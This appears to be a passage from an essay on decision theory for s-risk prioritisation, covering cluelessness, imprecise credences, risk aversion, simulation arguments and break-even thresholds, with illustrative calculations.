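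People disagree about whether imprecise credences are permissible. *Should you go with your best guess?* contends that the arguments for always having determinate beliefs are unconvincing. Defenders of precise credences point out that choosing is unavoidable, since even refusing the grant is a choice. But being forced to choose doesn't give the donor a reason to think one option has better consequences. The third person could toss a coin, or choose on grounds unrelated to s-risks.

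### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The example assumes that the donor at least knows what could happen. DiGiovanni has argued in a series of posts that people comparing actions by all their consequences usually don't know this. They have never thought of some outcomes, and they know others only in outline, such as "misaligned AIs take over", which covers futures of very different value. He calls this unawareness. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he replaces the single expected value of a strategy with a range, and argues that the ranges are too wide for comparing strategies.

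DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises:

- To prefer an action for the sake of its total consequences, people need some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add them all up would give it the higher expected value.
- If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason.
- They do understand the consequences of every action that coarsely.

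It follows that no one is justified in preferring any action on the basis of its total consequences. This would undermine the case for s-risk work, along with the case for any other cause that people justify this way. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since people can still care about honesty or be moved by compassion.

DiGiovanni rejects the objection that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so should cancel out, arguing that each newly discovered consideration breaks this symmetry by giving evidence about those still undiscovered. For example, a donor who learns that alignment work can cause near misses has some reason to suspect that other kinds of safety work have hidden dangers. But the donor also has some reason to suspect hidden benefits, and it is unclear how to weigh the two.

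Another objection is that the argument would make ordinary decisions impossible, because nobody foresees all the effects of taking a job or starting a company. DiGiovanni thinks intuition is trustworthy on a given scale if people understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded repeatedly in similar cases. Neither is true of a civilisation after superintelligence. This distinction is sensible, but it is one of degree, and nobody has shown how much understanding is enough. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry to radical scepticism. If people could hold only conclusions they can prove to a sceptic, they could believe almost nothing. Some people also find certain actions obviously better than others. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see an action's total consequences, so a confident verdict about them has to rest on beliefs about those consequences.

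In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, Vinding (2022) argues that people can know which strategies are good without knowing what will happen. A chess player can't foresee the position after 40 moves but knows not to give away pieces for nothing. Vinding accepts that uncertainty grows as goals become broader, but expects some strategies to remain fairly reliable. To reduce suffering, he suggests building up the movement of people working on it, spreading concern for suffering and promoting cooperation.

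Chess players learned their rules of thumb from huge numbers of games with known outcomes. No one has seen the outcome of any attempt to reduce astronomical suffering, so the analogy shows that such knowledge is possible but not that anyone has it. The suggested strategies also have known dangers. For instance, spreading concern for suffering could give threateners more victims to extort. DiGiovanni's main objection to building a movement is that its largest effects may be unintended, including effects on which values become locked in.

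Vinding replied in a 2026 essay, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which questions maximality. Under that rule, a single dissenting probability estimate can remove a clear preference, even if every other estimate in the range agrees. Vinding would let comparisons come in degrees. As an illustration only, he offers a simple method that compares the midpoints of the options' ranges of expected value. In the grant example, the midpoint between −32.5 and +55 is about +11, which counts mildly against the grant.

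However, the answer depends on where the range ends. If the highest plausible share of near misses is 20% instead of 30%, the midpoint becomes about −6 and the method favours the grant. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone could set the ends accurately enough, given how little people know about the consequences.

A commenter raised another problem, which is that adding identical consequences to both options can reverse the result. Vinding gives an example with four admissible ways of assigning probabilities:

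| | Expected values | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Same addition to both | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| A with the addition | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with the addition | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The method favours A before the addition and B after it, although the addition itself favours neither. Vinding says this may be defensible and that other graded methods might avoid it. He seems right that maximality discards too much when nearly all the plausible estimates agree. But a graded method helps with s-risks only if the evidence leans clearly one way, and it is still unclear whether it does, at least for alignment research.

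### When risk aversion favours extinction

Even with precise probabilities, people might reject expected value because they care especially about avoiding the worst outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that such risk aversion could turn the case for preventing extinction into a case for hastening it. In the paper's example, a donor can do nothing, support a Happy Future Fund that tries to secure a long and happy future, or support a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. The fund makes a long happy future more likely, but also a long miserable one, because it might lengthen the future without making it happy.

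The table uses Pettigrew's pattern of changes, with invented values and starting probabilities.

| Future | Value | Do nothing | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | 5% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10 | 35% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| Extinction within a century | 0 | 59% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| Long and miserable | −100 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
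| **Expected value** | | **7.50** | **7.72** | **7.48** |
| **Risk-weighted value** | | **−0.17** | **−0.29** | **0.18** |

The last row follows a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The calculation starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. The weight here is the square of the probability, so a 5% chance of the best future gets a weight of only 0.25%. For doing nothing, the sum is −100 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.40² × 10 + 0.05² × 90 = −0.17. The fund has the best expected value but the worst risk-weighted value.

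Pettigrew thinks a moral decision should reflect the risk attitudes of the people it affects, with more weight on the cautious ones. This is hard to apply because most of these people would exist only if humanity survives, so nobody can ask them about risk.

Buchak reached a different conclusion from the same theory in a 2019 lecture. She argued that people should prioritize preventing extinction over improving health today, but should prioritize improving health today over raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. Whether risk aversion favors preventing extinction therefore depends largely on whether preventing it also makes a miserable future more likely, as Pettigrew assumes it does.

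Another reply draws on Tarsney's work on background uncertainty. The universe may contain a vast and uncertain amount of happiness and suffering that nobody on Earth can affect. Given this uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value can also be at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Even a risk-averse person should then choose it. Tarsney thinks the background is probably uncertain enough to favour preventing extinction when that has the higher expected value, but calls this conclusion fragile because other reasonable estimates would reverse it.

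Pettigrew's three options also leave out work that makes a long future better without making it shorter. Suppose a programme moves 0.2 percentage points of probability from the long miserable future to the long happy one. Its expected value is 7.90 and its risk-weighted value is 0.27, both higher than those of all three options. A risk-averse donor who can find such a programme has a strong reason to fund work on s-risks and no reason to hasten extinction.

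Pettigrew notes that even without risk aversion, expected value might favour extinction if misery can be more extreme than happiness. If the long miserable future is worth less than −180 and the table's other numbers stay the same, the foundation has the highest expected value of the three.

### If the present is a simulation

Tomasik gives another reason to doubt that influencing the far future matters overwhelmingly more than helping people and animals now. A vast future civilisation might run many simulations of its early history. Most beings with experiences like ours could then be in short-lived simulations, unable to affect the far future. But they make the same choices as the people on the original Earth, so whenever someone decides to relieve suffering nearby, their simulated copies do too.

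Suppose the future contains 10³⁰ years of experience, and a billionth of it, 10²¹ years, takes place in simulations of this century. Eight billion people living for a century have roughly 10¹² years of experience, so there are about a billion copies of each person. One act could spare someone a year of suffering today. Another, if done on the original Earth, could remove suffering from a 10⁻¹⁸ share of all future experience, which is 10¹² years.

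If there are no simulations, the long-term act is a trillion times as valuable. With a billion simulated copies, it is only about a thousand times as valuable, because the short-term act spares a billion people a year of suffering each. A larger future doesn't restore the advantage, because in a future a million times larger, with the same share of resources spent on simulations, both acts would do a million times as much good.

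The argument assumes that the simulated people are sentient and act as the originals do, and it depends on the unknown share of computing power used for simulations. If there is a 1% chance that a future civilisation runs these simulations, the expected number of copies is about ten million, and the long-term act is about 100,000 times as valuable as the short-term one. Simulations therefore lower the relative value of s-risk work, perhaps a great deal, but they don't by themselves show that short-term work is better.

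### Decisions without a precise probability

Some decisions can be made without a single probability estimate, by calculating how much an action would have to change a probability to be worthwhile. In an example from Pettigrew, a donation for malaria nets adds 630 years of life in expectation, while human survival would add about 9 × 10¹⁸. The same money would do more good if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 630 / (9 × 10¹⁸), or 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. For s-risks, one can calculate a similar threshold from years of suffering, or use the break-even exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

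A threshold settles the question if every plausible estimate falls on the same side of it. If the plausible effects include harmful ones, as with the alignment grant, no positive threshold can settle it. Larger stakes also push the threshold closer to zero. A donor who assumes that Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake would need to believe in only a tiny influence, so the calculation would justify almost any project that seemed to help at all, which brings back the problem of fanaticism.

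Another option is to rank possible s-risks, which requires only their relative expected suffering. Suppose one risk has a 0.1% chance of causing 100 units of suffering among digital minds, and another has a 5% chance of causing one unit among the same kind of minds. The less likely risk contributes twice as much expected suffering (0.1 units against 0.05), whatever moral weight those minds have. This comparison doesn't work if one risk involves digital minds and the other involves wild animals, because their moral weights may differ.

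Priorities also depend on how much researchers can reduce each risk. Suppose the rarer kind of risk carries twice as much expected suffering as the more common kind. If researchers could cut the probability of the rarer kind by 1% and that of the more common kind by 10%, work on the more common kind would prevent five times as much expected suffering.

People can also pay for research before deciding. Suppose the donor in the grant example thinks it equally likely that 5% or 30% of the moved probability goes to near misses. Without more information, the donor should refuse the grant because it does harm on average. A study that revealed the true share would let the donor make the grant only if the share were 5%, which would lower the probability of an s-risk by about 16 in a billion on average. If the donor gave the 5% share only a 10% chance, the average reduction would be about 3 in a billion.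 How much to spend on the study still depends on these odds, but a perfectly reliable and harmless study has some value unless the donor is already certain of the share.

Real studies can be wrong, and some can do harm. Pettigrew mentions research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for natural mutations, and notes that imagining the worst uses of AI could likewise give bad actors a blueprint. A study's results may also come too late to affect which values get locked in.

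DiGiovanni suggests research that could give results sooner. Forecasters could test their methods in fields that differ in how often discoveries overturn earlier conclusions, and see which methods stay accurate where this happens more often. Even the best of these methods might fail for a civilisation unlike any that forecasters have been able to study.
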